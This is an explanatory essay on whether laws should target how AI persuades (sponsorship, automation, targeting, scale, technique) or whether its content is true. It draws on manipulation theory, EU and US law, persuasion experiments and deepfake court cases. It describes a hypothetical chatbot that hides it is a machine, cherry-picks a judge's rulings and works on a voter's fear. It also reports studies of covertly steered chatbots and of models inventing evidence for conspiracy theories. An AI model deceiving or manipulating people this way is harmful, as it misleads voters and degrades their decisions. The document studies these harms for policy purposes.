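# Regulating AI persuasion by its mechanism instead of by the truth of its content

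## Two things a rule on persuasion can aim at

Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, and governments have long set limits on it. Some limits are falsity rules, which apply because a statement or image is untrue or deceptive in what it says. Others are mechanism rules, which apply whatever the message says because of how the influence works: who pays for it, whether a machine delivers it, whose data shape it, how many copies go out or what technique it uses. Schneier on Security's *The Peril of Persuasion in the Big Tech Age* gives a US example of each. The Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency, enforces laws against untruthful or misleading product claims, and political advertisers must identify themselves in television ads. The identification requirement is a mechanism rule because even an accurate ad breaks it if the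 sponsor isn't named.

Chatbots have made the choice between the two more pressing, because one program can talk privately with each of many thousands of people. In the 2026 US midterm elections, a growing number of campaigns texted voters through AI agents, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*. Campaigns give these agents approved material and instructions on how to engage voters. The agents can hold thousands of conversations a day, recording what voters care about and sometimes trying to change their minds.

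### A case with no false statement

Deseret News (2026) reported that in Wisconsin's 2026 Supreme Court race, the Democrat-aligned political action committee Defend Our Courts hired a company, Convos, to text more than a million voters. The texts led to over 10,000 conversations in less than three weeks. Convos had trained its chatbot on candidate Chris Taylor's voting history and policy positions. Taylor won by a large margin, but that doesn't show how many votes the chatbot changed.

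In a second version of the case, the group behind the texts leaves out its name, and the chatbot doesn't disclose that it is a machine. A voter writes back that she is worried about her father, who lives in a care home. The chatbot has a purchased file of data on her and replies with four true statements about how one candidate, a sitting judge, has ruled in care-home cases. It omits two of the judge's rulings that point the other way, and she changes her vote.

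A rule against false claims does not cover this conversation, because nothing in it is false. Twenty-nine American states ban political deepfakes (AI-generated images, videos or voices) or require a label on them, but those laws do not cover it either. As Deseret News pointed out, they do not affect how a chatbot describes a candidate.

A legislator could broaden the definition of falsity. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) discuss a distinction between narrow truthfulness, which means not stating falsehoods, and broad truthfulness, which also means not using true statements to mislead. The chatbot that omitted two rulings meets only the narrow standard. Burtell and Woodside think the broad standard is probably more desirable and the narrow one more feasible. In politics, the broad standard raises a worse problem than technical difficulty, because an official would have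 to decide which facts a fair account of a judge's record must include.

Mechanism rules start from other facts in the same case, and five properties of the influence give them something to hold on to:

- **Sponsorship:** the group that paid for the texts did not name itself.
- **Automation:** the voter did not know that she was writing to a machine.
- **Targeting:** data about her shaped the answer she got.
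- **Scale:** the same system was holding thousands of such conversations, and could have run them under many different senders' names.
- **Technique:** the chatbot worked on her fear for her father while it held back facts that bore on her decision.

Whether any of these breaks a law depends on the place and the wording. Javaid (2026) reported in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell recipients in the first message if they are dealing with a virtual assistant. Such a notice doesn't tell voters who is sponsoring the message, which is the main thing some of them want to know. Stefanie Party, a Cleveland resident who was getting up to five political texts a day, told Javaid that even with a chatbot claiming to give her good information, "I really have no idea who's on the other side of that." Disclosure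 is also limited because, as Burtell and Woodside noted early on, an AI may persuade people even when they know it is an AI.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

If everything the chatbot wrote was true, what was wrong with its conduct? The most influential answer comes from Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019). *Online Manipulation* defines manipulation as hidden influence and distinguishes it from persuasion, coercion and deception with the example of a car-dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. She can argue that summer shoppers stay out longer, so late hours mean more commission, or she can offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion in the narrow sense that Susser and colleagues prefer, an open appeal to someone's capacity for conscious choice. If she threatens to fire anyone who refuses, she coerces them by removing every acceptable alternative, but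 they still know exactly why they comply. If she makes that threat without having the power to fire anyone, she deceives them by causing a false belief.

On this account, deception is one of several tools of manipulation, and a person can also manipulate with the truth. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who loves martinis, worries about gaining weight and plans an evening of drinking that she agrees she should skip. Her friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know she will see them, and she stays sober. They argue that her friends manipulated her, even though the decision was better by her own standards, because she acted on other people's plans without knowing it. If the friends had instead waved martinis under her nose, she could have seen what they were doing and weighed it, so they would not have manipulated her. Susser and colleagues apply the same test to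 Minnesota, which tried to get more residents to pay their taxes by telling them that 90% already did. The figure was true, but the message was still plausibly manipulative if its purpose was hidden.

The simplest philosophical case for mechanism rules is that truth does not make an influence respectful. But manipulation is hard to prove. Susser and colleagues concede that it is a "success concept", meaning that nobody has been manipulated until the attempt has affected a decision, and evidence of that effect may be impossible to get. They therefore turn to manipulative *practices*, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. These practices must be hidden. They typically also exploit some weakness in how people decide and are targeted, and closer targeting makes them worse. Legislators can likewise regulate either the effect or the practice. A rule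 that requires proof of a changed vote is close to unenforceable against a single private conversation, while a rule against the practice avoids this problem because it does not require that proof.

Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft, denies that manipulation has to be hidden. In *(Online) manipulation* (2021), he argues that plenty of it happens in plain sight. A father who tells his adult daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York is manipulating her with guilt, even if she knows it. A marketing expert approaching thirty understands why she keeps seeing advertisements for baby products, but they still make her doubt her decision not to have children. Klenk also argues that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation once the target saw through it, and whether a salesman did wrong would depend on how alert his customer was. He thinks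 this view puts the burden on the victim and tempts governments to educate the public when they should be legislating against the perpetrators.

Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and picks a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons for doing so. Susser and colleagues had an answer to cases where the influence is not hidden: a person who knows that someone is tempting or guilting her has either been coerced, if she cannot resist, or been moved by bad reasons. That seems strained for the baby advertisements, where nothing forces the woman and "bad reasons" hardly describes her situation. But their shift from manipulation to manipulative practices greatly weakens Klenk's complaint about alert customers, since a practice can be manipulative even when one target notices it.

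The dispute matters to a regulator because it affects which remedy will work. A clear label largely fixes the problem if the wrong lies in hiding, but a fully labelled chatbot can still manipulate if the wrong lies in carelessness about reasons. An operator closely fits Klenk's definition if it tunes a system only on how many voters switch, without checking whether the system's answers give them reason to.

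Another way to avoid the dispute is to leave hiddenness out of the definition, as *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a paper written largely at Google DeepMind, does. The paper uses persuasion as the umbrella term for both manipulation and rational persuasion, which works through relevant facts and sound reasons. Under its definition, an AI output is manipulative if it is likely to change beliefs, preferences or behaviour, does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, and is likely to degrade the person's decision-making in the process.

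El-Sayed and colleagues separate process harm, the damage that manipulation does to someone's ability to decide, from outcome harm, the harm that results from the decision. AI companies had mostly policed outcomes, for instance by blocking text that encourages self-harm. But outcomes vary from person to person, so advice to count calories may help one user and injure another who is already underweight. El-Sayed and colleagues argue that people agree more readily about process harms, that developers can act on them sooner, and that fixing them prevents many bad outcomes.

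The paper ranks six mechanisms by their risk of process harm. Deception and lack of transparency rank highest, along with manipulative strategies such as fearmongering and gaslighting. Human-like presentation, building trust and rapport, and altering how choices appear rank in the middle. Personalisation ranks lowest because fitting a sound argument to its listener does not by itself impair anyone's judgment, although it can make a manipulative tactic work better. On this scale, the Wisconsin-style chatbot's worst feature is that it doesn't disclose that it is a machine. Its omission of two rulings is of middling concern, since cherry-picking is a way of altering how a choice appears, and its use of a purchased data file matters least. European legislators took a different view of personal data and put strict conditions on its use in political advertising.

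The ranking should be applied to law with caution, for two reasons. First, El-Sayed and colleagues use "mechanism" to mean psychological processes and the model features that trigger them, so their list excludes secret funding and the mass posting of identical messages. They also do not address government rules. Second, they acknowledge that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite good evidence and shame a client about their body in the same session.

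### From content to behaviour

Security teams at social media companies had already adopted the idea of acting on conduct and leaving the message alone. The best-known version of the idea comes from Camille François, then a researcher at the network-analysis firm Graphika and at Harvard. *Actors, Behaviors, Content* (François, 2019) divides disinformation into manipulative actors, who hide their identity and intent; deceptive behaviour, the techniques that let a few people look like many; and harmful content. François observed that the American public debate had focused on actors, governments on content, and the technology industry on behaviour.

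The industry's choice grew out of cybersecurity, and the detection methods can resemble those used to catch spam. In 2018, Facebook began enforcing a policy against "coordinated inauthentic behavior", in which networks of accounts hide who runs them and act together to mislead people about who is speaking. When it removed 200 pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines in March 2019, it said it was acting "based on their behavior, not the content they posted". Later analysis found hate speech and doctored photographs of politicians in the same network, but Facebook had not needed to judge that content to remove the network.

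Democracy Digest's *A Disinformation ABC* reported that the transatlantic working group that published François's paper urged policy makers to concentrate on bad actors and deceptive behaviour, because much of what people call fake news may be protected speech. François thought consumer-protection law might be especially well suited to deceptive behaviour. She also saw why governments had preferred to regulate content. Anyone can read a post, but the patterns that reveal a deceptive network are visible mostly to the platform that hosts it. A regulator enforcing a rule on mechanism doesn't have to decide what is true, but it does need evidence that platforms hold.

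Her example of a behaviour rule was California's bot law, but the wording she quoted also contains a falsity test. The law forbids using a bot with intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to knowingly deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to influence a purchase or a vote. A bot that hides what it is but states only facts may well fall outside the law.

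Brookings' *Adding a D to the ABC disinformation framework* later proposed distribution as a fourth element of the scheme, and Pamment's *Crafting an EU Disinformation Framework* added degree and effect. François was writing about public campaigns, which deceive by faking a crowd. A chatbot that talks to one voter in private needs no crowd, so targeting and technique have to be included alongside the sponsors, bots and fake accounts she had in mind.

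### The legal vocabulary

The EU's main law on political advertising is now Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising (TTPA), which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. It requires political ads to carry a label and a notice with the sponsor's name and the sums paid. *Regulating Political Advertising in the EU* explains that the regulation permits online targeting with personal data only under conditions including explicit consent.

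The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It imposes stricter duties on riskier systems. It bans a few practices, including certain manipulative techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and requires providers to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with a machine.

Dark-pattern law is the part of consumer law that covers interface designs that steer users into choices they would probably not make if they saw the options clearly, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and nine to cancel. In the EU, it comes mainly from the rules on unfair commercial practices and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission and the states bring most of the cases.

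The AI Act's ban and EU consumer law both test for material distortion, which occurs when a practice appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and so changes what they do. This test is close to the success concept that Susser and colleagues found hard to prove.

In the United States, a rule on persuasion must also satisfy the First Amendment, which limits how government at any level may regulate speech. Courts first ask whether the rule is content-based, meaning that it applies because of the topic or message, or content-neutral. A city's ban on loudspeakers after ten at night is content-neutral, since an officer can enforce it without listening to the words, but a ban covering only loudspeakers that carry campaign speeches is content-based. Content-based rules generally face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, which requires the government to show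 a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Most laws fail this test. Content-neutral rules face an easier one, which requires an important interest and a rule that doesn't burden much more speech than that interest requires. Product advertising gets weaker protection than political speech, and misleading product claims get none, which is why the Federal Trade Commission can pursue the seller of the useless pill.

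A mechanism rule can still fail to be content-neutral. There is a good argument that requiring every automated account to identify itself, whatever it talks about, is neutral. A duty that applies only to messages about elections singles out a topic, even if nobody checks whether the messages are true. Rules on technique are the most open to challenge as content-based, because an official has to read a text to tell whether it plays on a voter's fear for her father.

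## What makes AI persuasive, and what accuracy has to do with it

A legislator who wants to regulate how a chatbot persuades has to know what makes it persuasive. The most important factor might be its use of personal data, its appeals to a voter's fear, or the voter not knowing that a machine is writing. Since 2025, several teams have run experiments large enough to compare some of these factors. The biggest gains in persuasion came from supplying many factual claims very quickly, which people rarely think of as a trick. Some of the claims were false, but they don't seem to account for most of the effect.

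### What moves people

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025), the largest of these studies, had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after chatting, for nine minutes on average, with a model instructed to persuade them. Averaged across versions of the experiment, the chat left people 9.4 points closer to the model's position than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 41% more in conversation than with a 200-word written argument, and over a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

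Bigger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used for their initial training. Post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness.

The researchers also tried post-training aimed only at persuasion. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how far a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open models, which anyone can download and modify, 2.3 points more persuasive. A small open model became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The gain was only about 0.6 points for the big companies'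 own models.

Instructions also affected how persuasive the models were. Models told to focus on facts and evidence moved people's views by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Two methods well regarded by campaigners did worse than the basic instruction to be persuasive: reframing an argument in the listener's moral terms, and asking about their views at length before arguing. Personal data about the listener added just 0.4 points.

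The most persuasive settings tended to produce more checkable factual claims per conversation. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across the versions tested. This is a correlation, because the team randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. An instruction to use facts could also change a model's tone or the structure of its arguments.

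### Accuracy falls as persuasion rises

Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with a search-enabled language model, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. They found 81% of the claims accurate, but changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate.

| Change to the system | Persuasion | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o in place of the older one | 3.5 points higher | 12.5 points lower |
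| Reward model added to open models | 2.3 points higher | 2.2 points lower |
| Instruction to rely on facts | 2.3 points higher on average | 62% for the newer GPT-4o, against 78% with other instructions |
| Open models trained to copy successful conversations | No clear change | 4.9 points higher |

The most persuasive combination of settings had an effect of 15.9 points, and 26.1 points among people who initially disagreed. With these settings, the models made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or about seven, were inaccurate. In the average version, they made 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

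False claims are probably not what makes the chatbot persuasive, so a rule against them may not make it less so. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But inaccurate claims also didn't predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. The inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of pushing a model to produce more evidence, which leads it to produce more bad evidence too.

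That limits what a rule against false claims can do. If a regulator could remove every false claim from the most persuasive conversations, each would still contain about sixteen accurate claims, nearly three times the total number of claims in the average conversation. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, most of the effect would remain.

Policing the claims would also be politically awkward. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the 2024 US, 2025 Canadian or 2025 Polish election. The US experiment had more than 2,000 participants. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris. Smithsonian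 Magazine reported that Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump after talking to a pro-Trump chatbot, and that the effects in Canada and Poland were larger. These shifts are bigger than researchers typically find for video advertisements.

Vargiu and Nai (2025) pointed out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, that the chatbots' facts were less reliable when they supported right-wing positions. Nature Asia (2025) quoted them as adding that this imbalance persisted "even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". An official who checked both sides' chatbots by the same standard would therefore find more violations on the right, and would struggle to convince the right that the standard was the same. Rules on sponsorship or automation don't create this problem.

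### Faster than a debater

The 2025 experiments left open whether the number of claims causes persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) came closer to an answer by slowing the AI down. They ran four experiments with 6,923 people, who chatted by text without being told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, the best performers in a persuasion tournament, 19 professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

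Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, the debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points and the canvassers by 6.9. The AI moved it by 13.9 points in the two experiments that involved debaters. Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their effect rose to 9.7 points, a gain small enough to be due to chance.

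The debaters typically took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether listeners felt that their partner had lied bore almost no relation to how much of what the partner wrote was false.

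This is better evidence than the earlier correlation, but it isn't conclusive. The researchers limited length and speed together, so their experiment can't show which of the two matters. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) asked a chatbot that argues against conspiracy theories to be brief, which cut its claims from about 26 to 18 per conversation, and found no loss of effect. However, their experiment could reliably detect only a large loss, and they removed a third of the claims, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues removed two thirds. Perhaps about 18 well-chosen claims are enough.

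Many claims made quickly in one conversation don't fit any of the five legal properties well. Scale rules deal with numbers of copies, accounts and speakers, but here one speaker is talking to one person. Technique rules cover pressure or the exploitation of a weakness, whereas a long list of facts looks like the rational persuasion that El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish from manipulation. Targeting rules address the weakest lever in the 2025 experiments. Automation is the nearest match, since no human can type that fast, but a duty to tell voters that they are talking to a machine does not slow the machine down.

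A legislature could cap the length or pace of automated political messages. On this evidence, the cap would reduce a chatbot's persuasiveness to about that of a very good human debater. It would also limit true information along with false, and make the chatbot worse at answering voters who want a full answer.

Another option is to regulate what the operator optimises for. A system that picks the reply most likely to move the listener comes very close to Klenk's careless influence, and an inspector could find evidence of it in a company's files without judging whether any statement is true. However, using a reward model to select replies produced only a small gain on the leading companies' models, so a ban would make them only slightly less persuasive and would have to be justified by the operator's indifference to reasons.

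Persuasion also changed behaviour, at least when the stakes were low. In the last of the four experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers who had raised money for that charity increased donations by about 7 pence per person over the control group, and the AI increased them by about 21 pence. But neither effect was detectable when people decided again whether to donate four and a half months later. On the political issues, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers asked again after five to ten months. A campaign would therefore benefit most from using such a system in the days before a vote, which leaves a regulator little time to act.

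### Hidden steering and consent

All these experiments guaranteed that a persuasive conversation took place. In ordinary life, people ask chatbots for recipes or help with letters, and a company that wanted to shift their politics would have to introduce its view into those conversations without putting them off. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well that works. They built their own chatbot, recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, and gave them four weeks to get used to it. Then they randomly split 3,160 of them into three groups for eight weeks.

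One group used an ordinary chatbot. The second used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The third used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had a single openly persuasive conversation about the same policy.

The secret steering moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread). The open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. After seeing the data, Velez and colleagues also estimated how each would affect a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month. Eight weeks of steering would shift the vote by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the one open conversation would shift it by 21 points. These figures count people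 who change sides, so they are not on the same scale as the 0-to-100 ratings in the other experiments.

Much of the weakness came from lack of opportunity. After five weeks, only a third of the second group had encountered any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40% never encountered one. The mentions were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. But rarity can't fully explain the weak effect, because people whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many chances to argue were no more persuaded than the rest.

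The result doesn't show that concealment weakens persuasion, because the two treatments also differed in length and focus, and the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, before it had time to fade. In a side experiment, they secretly instructed the chatbot to speak well of social media and paid people to discuss that subject with it. This moved opinion by 0.17 standard deviations, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. So hidden slant can work when the user has already chosen the topic. This matters for people who ask a chatbot about an election, although such conversations made up only about 0.5% of US use of Anthropic's Claude in one week of September 2026.

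An AI seems to lose little of its persuasive power when people know it is trying to persuade them. In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues warned some participants that the AI would try to change their minds. Belief in the conspiracy theory fell by 9.1 points in that group and by 10.9 points in the group that wasn't warned, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot in Lin and colleagues' study also persuaded participants, even though they knew it would try to.

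If hiding a chatbot's aim adds so little to its persuasiveness, a rule against hiding it needs another justification, and the obvious one is consent. A person who knows that a chatbot is arguing a case can argue back, discount what she reads or close the window. Many people avoid political content when they have the choice, and covert steering takes that choice away. Susser and colleagues described this wrong, which occurs even if the steering fails. Researchers have paid it little attention. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) observe in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most studies measure how attitudes change when exposure is forced, not whether people consider the outreach legitimate.

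Researchers needed a randomised trial with thousands of people to detect any effect from the secret steering. A ban that requires proof of material distortion would therefore almost never catch such steering, but a duty to disclose the instruction would. That duty is also enforceable to some degree, because covert steering has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Velez and colleagues suggest that outside auditors could ask a chatbot the same questions over time and watch for changes in its answers. Users noticed the steering themselves, rating the steered chatbot as slightly more biased and saying they were less willing to keep using it.

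Reach also limits open persuasion. The Wisconsin campaign got only about one conversation for every hundred voters it texted. Even if each conversation had changed votes at the rate of the basic-income experiment, the shift among everyone it texted would have been about 0.2 percentage points. That could decide a close race, but it is far from control over the electorate.

### The same method corrects false beliefs

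Regulators could respond to these findings by limiting persuasive power directly, for example by restricting any system that moves opinion by more than a set amount in tests. Such a rule could also restrict systems that correct false beliefs. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that a conversation with an AI could substantially reduce people's belief in a conspiracy theory that they themselves had named. Earlier corrections usually had modest effects, which often shrank or vanished among committed believers.

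The result held up when *Just the Facts* repeated the experiment with newer groups of Americans, 2,193 in all. In its second study, belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale, while people who chatted about something unrelated moved by only 1.4 points. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to theories about events still in the news. A limit on persuasive power would restrict these chatbots, along with the one that raised money for Save the Children.

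Unfortunately, the method can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues recruited 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had an AI argue for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version had about the same effect. People rated the AI that promoted the theories as more informative than the one that argued against them, and its arguments as stronger. A test of persuasive power would give both nearly the same score.

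When the researchers instructed the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the share of false claims in conversations promoting a theory dropped from 23% to 6%. The rise in belief dropped by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, while the AI that argued against the theories stayed about as effective as before. The rise was smaller partly because the AI sometimes refused to promote the theory or ended up arguing against it.

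This is the best evidence for regulating truth, though it seems to conflict with the finding that false claims add nothing to persuasion on political issues. The subject matter probably explains the difference. About nine in ten of the conspiracy theories were false, so an honest advocate soon runs short of true things to say for them. On tax or immigration, both sides can fill a conversation with true statements. A truthfulness requirement should therefore do a lot against factual delusions but much less in ordinary politics, where campaigns spend their money.

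Such a truthfulness requirement also differs from a law that punishes individual false statements, because it applies to the system's design. Some developers already meet a similar standard. When the researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories and allowed it to invent evidence, it mostly refused or argued the opposite, and belief fell by 14 points. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 complied. False claims made up 41% of Claude's claims, 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's, yet Claude raised belief at least as much as the other two. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), a separate comparison of seven models with 19,145 participants, also found Anthropic's models the most persuasive and Grok the least. The companies most affected by a limit on persuasive power would therefore differ from those most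 affected by a limit on false claims.

Even the truthful version increased people's belief in theories that were nearly all false. Costello and colleagues found that the AI did this largely with accurate statements. It picked suggestive facts, left out context and combined true claims to imply something untrue. The chatbot that leaves out two of a judge's rulings misleads people in the same way.

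## Rules that ban false political content, and what courts did to them

To enforce a law against false political content, someone in authority has to decide that the content is false, and usually also has to show that the speaker knew this or didn't care. They need to finish before the vote, because a later ruling can't help people who have already voted. Montana ran into all of these difficulties in 2026.

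Montana had passed a law on deepfakes in election material the year before. During the primary season, a political committee called Accountability in State Government sent out mailers attacking candidates for the legislature. Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law* reported that the mailers used real photos, altered to add pride flags and buttons, and accused the candidates of pushing a "woke agenda" with taxpayers' money. Three candidates complained to the Commissioner of Political Practices, the state's campaign regulator.

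The pictures were false as photographs, because the candidates had not posed with the flags. But *Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel v. Austin Knudsen* (2026), published by HLLI, the legal institute that represents the committee, describes the flags as symbols of legislation the candidates had supported. On that reading, the mailers were a comment on voting records, and a commissioner who called them false would be taking a side in the campaign.

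The commissioner began investigating in April. In August, just before a court hearing about the law, he conceded that the mailers were satire and said he would dismiss the complaints, according to HLLI. By then the primary was over. The legislature had tried to prevent such delays in court. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Injunctive and civil relief* (2025), a candidate can sue to stop a deepfake, and the judge must put the case ahead of all others if the harm is present or continuing, which leaves very little time to decide a question that took the commissioner four months.

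States also differ on what they must prove about the speaker. Some require intent to deceive, while others penalise distributors who knew or should have known that the content was fabricated, as MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* explains. The second standard is easier to meet, but it can also cover someone who carelessly shares a clip in good faith.

Deepfake laws at least narrow the question of truth. California's required deciding only whether a video would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record, not whether a candidate was corrupt. Even this proved difficult. When the judge asked about the parody video that had started the lawsuit, the state's lawyers would not say whether the law covered it.

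X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) gives a harder example, a five-second clip from the 2024 campaign in which JD Vance says that Democrats want to attack Republicans as anti-union "and sometimes the shoe fits". The clip stops just before he adds "but not me and not Donald Trump". X Corp., which owns the social network X, was arguing against the law, but its example is fair. Every word in the clip is Vance's own, and it misleads by omission, which a test of authenticity doesn't clearly catch.

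### Why the Constitution protects some lies

The main obstacle to these laws in the United States is the Supreme Court's 2012 decision in *United States v. Alvarez*. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, had told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor. This was a lie, and the federal Stolen Valor Act made it a crime. The Court struck down the Act by six votes to three.

No single opinion had a majority. Four justices said that the First Amendment does not stop protecting speech just because it is false. The government can punish fraud, defamation and perjury because those lies do identifiable harm, such as taking a victim's money or corrupting a trial. The four justices feared that without such a limit, the government could list subjects on which lying was a crime. Two more justices applied a less strict test and still rejected the law, partly because it did not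 require proof that the lie had hurt anyone. Congress then passed a narrower law against lying about medals to get money or some other tangible benefit.

A legislature can therefore tie a falsity rule to a recognised harm, or it can regulate lies more broadly and try to survive strict scrutiny. California argued that its deepfake laws did the first, because the lies in question caused "specific tangible harms" and so had no protection, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in its *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). Fraud requires that someone relied on the lie and was harmed as a result, but the California law required only that a deepfake be "reasonably likely" to do harm.

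### The state laws in court

State legislatures have kept passing these laws anyway. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019-Present* counted 28 states with laws on deepfakes in political communications in January 2026. By June the National Conference of State Legislatures counted 31, according to Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle to keep up* (2026). Of those 31, 28 required a disclosure, and Maryland, Minnesota and Texas prohibited certain deepfakes even when labeled. Feilian Huang and Yujia Liu put the number at 33 by September in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Huang & Liu on the First AI-Saturated Election* (2026). The counts may use different definitions.

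Courts have ruled on five of the laws, and the state lost four times.

| Law | Court and date | Result | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2655, on platforms | Federal district court, August 2025 | Permanent injunction for X and Rumble | Federal law protecting platforms |
| California AB 2839, on people who distribute deepfakes | Same court, 29 August 2025 | Permanent injunction for the plaintiffs | Free speech; vagueness |
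| Hawaii's criminal deepfake law | Federal district court, January 2026 | Law struck down | Free speech |
| Minnesota's 2023 ban | Federal appeals court, 9 February 2026 | Ban stays in force during the lawsuit | Challenger waited too long |
| Montana Senate Bill 25 | Federal district court, 16 September 2026 | Preliminary injunction for the plaintiffs | Free speech |

*Kohls v. Bonta* and related suits in California grew out of a parody campaign ad in which Christopher Kohls used AI to imitate Kamala Harris's voice and have her call herself a "diversity hire". Elon Musk reposted it, and Governor Gavin Newsom replied that this kind of manipulation should be illegal. Newsom signed AB 2839 in September 2024, and Kohls sued the same day. The law let almost anyone who received a materially deceptive deepfake about an election sue whoever distributed it.

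Judge John Mendez found that AB 2839 discriminated by topic, by speaker and by viewpoint. The viewpoint finding is the most useful to anyone drafting such a law. AB 2839 covered fakes that were likely to harm a candidate or undermine confidence in an election, so a fake that made a candidate look heroic was legal. Legislators may have meant this limit to keep the law narrow, but it counted against them in court, because a law that punishes attacks on politicians and permits flattery favours one side.

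Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, but the law failed strict scrutiny because the state had not shown that less restrictive alternatives would be inadequate. The alternatives he listed were existing laws on defamation, privacy and copyright, public education, and fact-checking, including Community Notes, which lets X users add corrections to posts. He also found the law too vague. For example, whether a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders hurts that candidate depends on who is watching.

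Fact-checking is a reasonable response to a video that millions of people can see, but a much weaker one when a chatbot texts a single voter, because nobody else is there to see the false claim and correct it. The judge had no reason to consider such conversations, because AB 2839 covered only audio and visual media.

AB 2655 required platforms with at least a million users in California to answer users' reports of deceptive deepfakes within 36 hours and to label or remove the content within 72. Mendez ruled that the law conflicted with Section 230, the federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, because removing and labelling posts is what publishers do. He did not decide whether AB 2655 violated the First Amendment. X Corp. also reported his concern that platforms could not be expected to know what each politician had or hadn't said. At least 866 people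 counted as candidates in the 2026 cycle.

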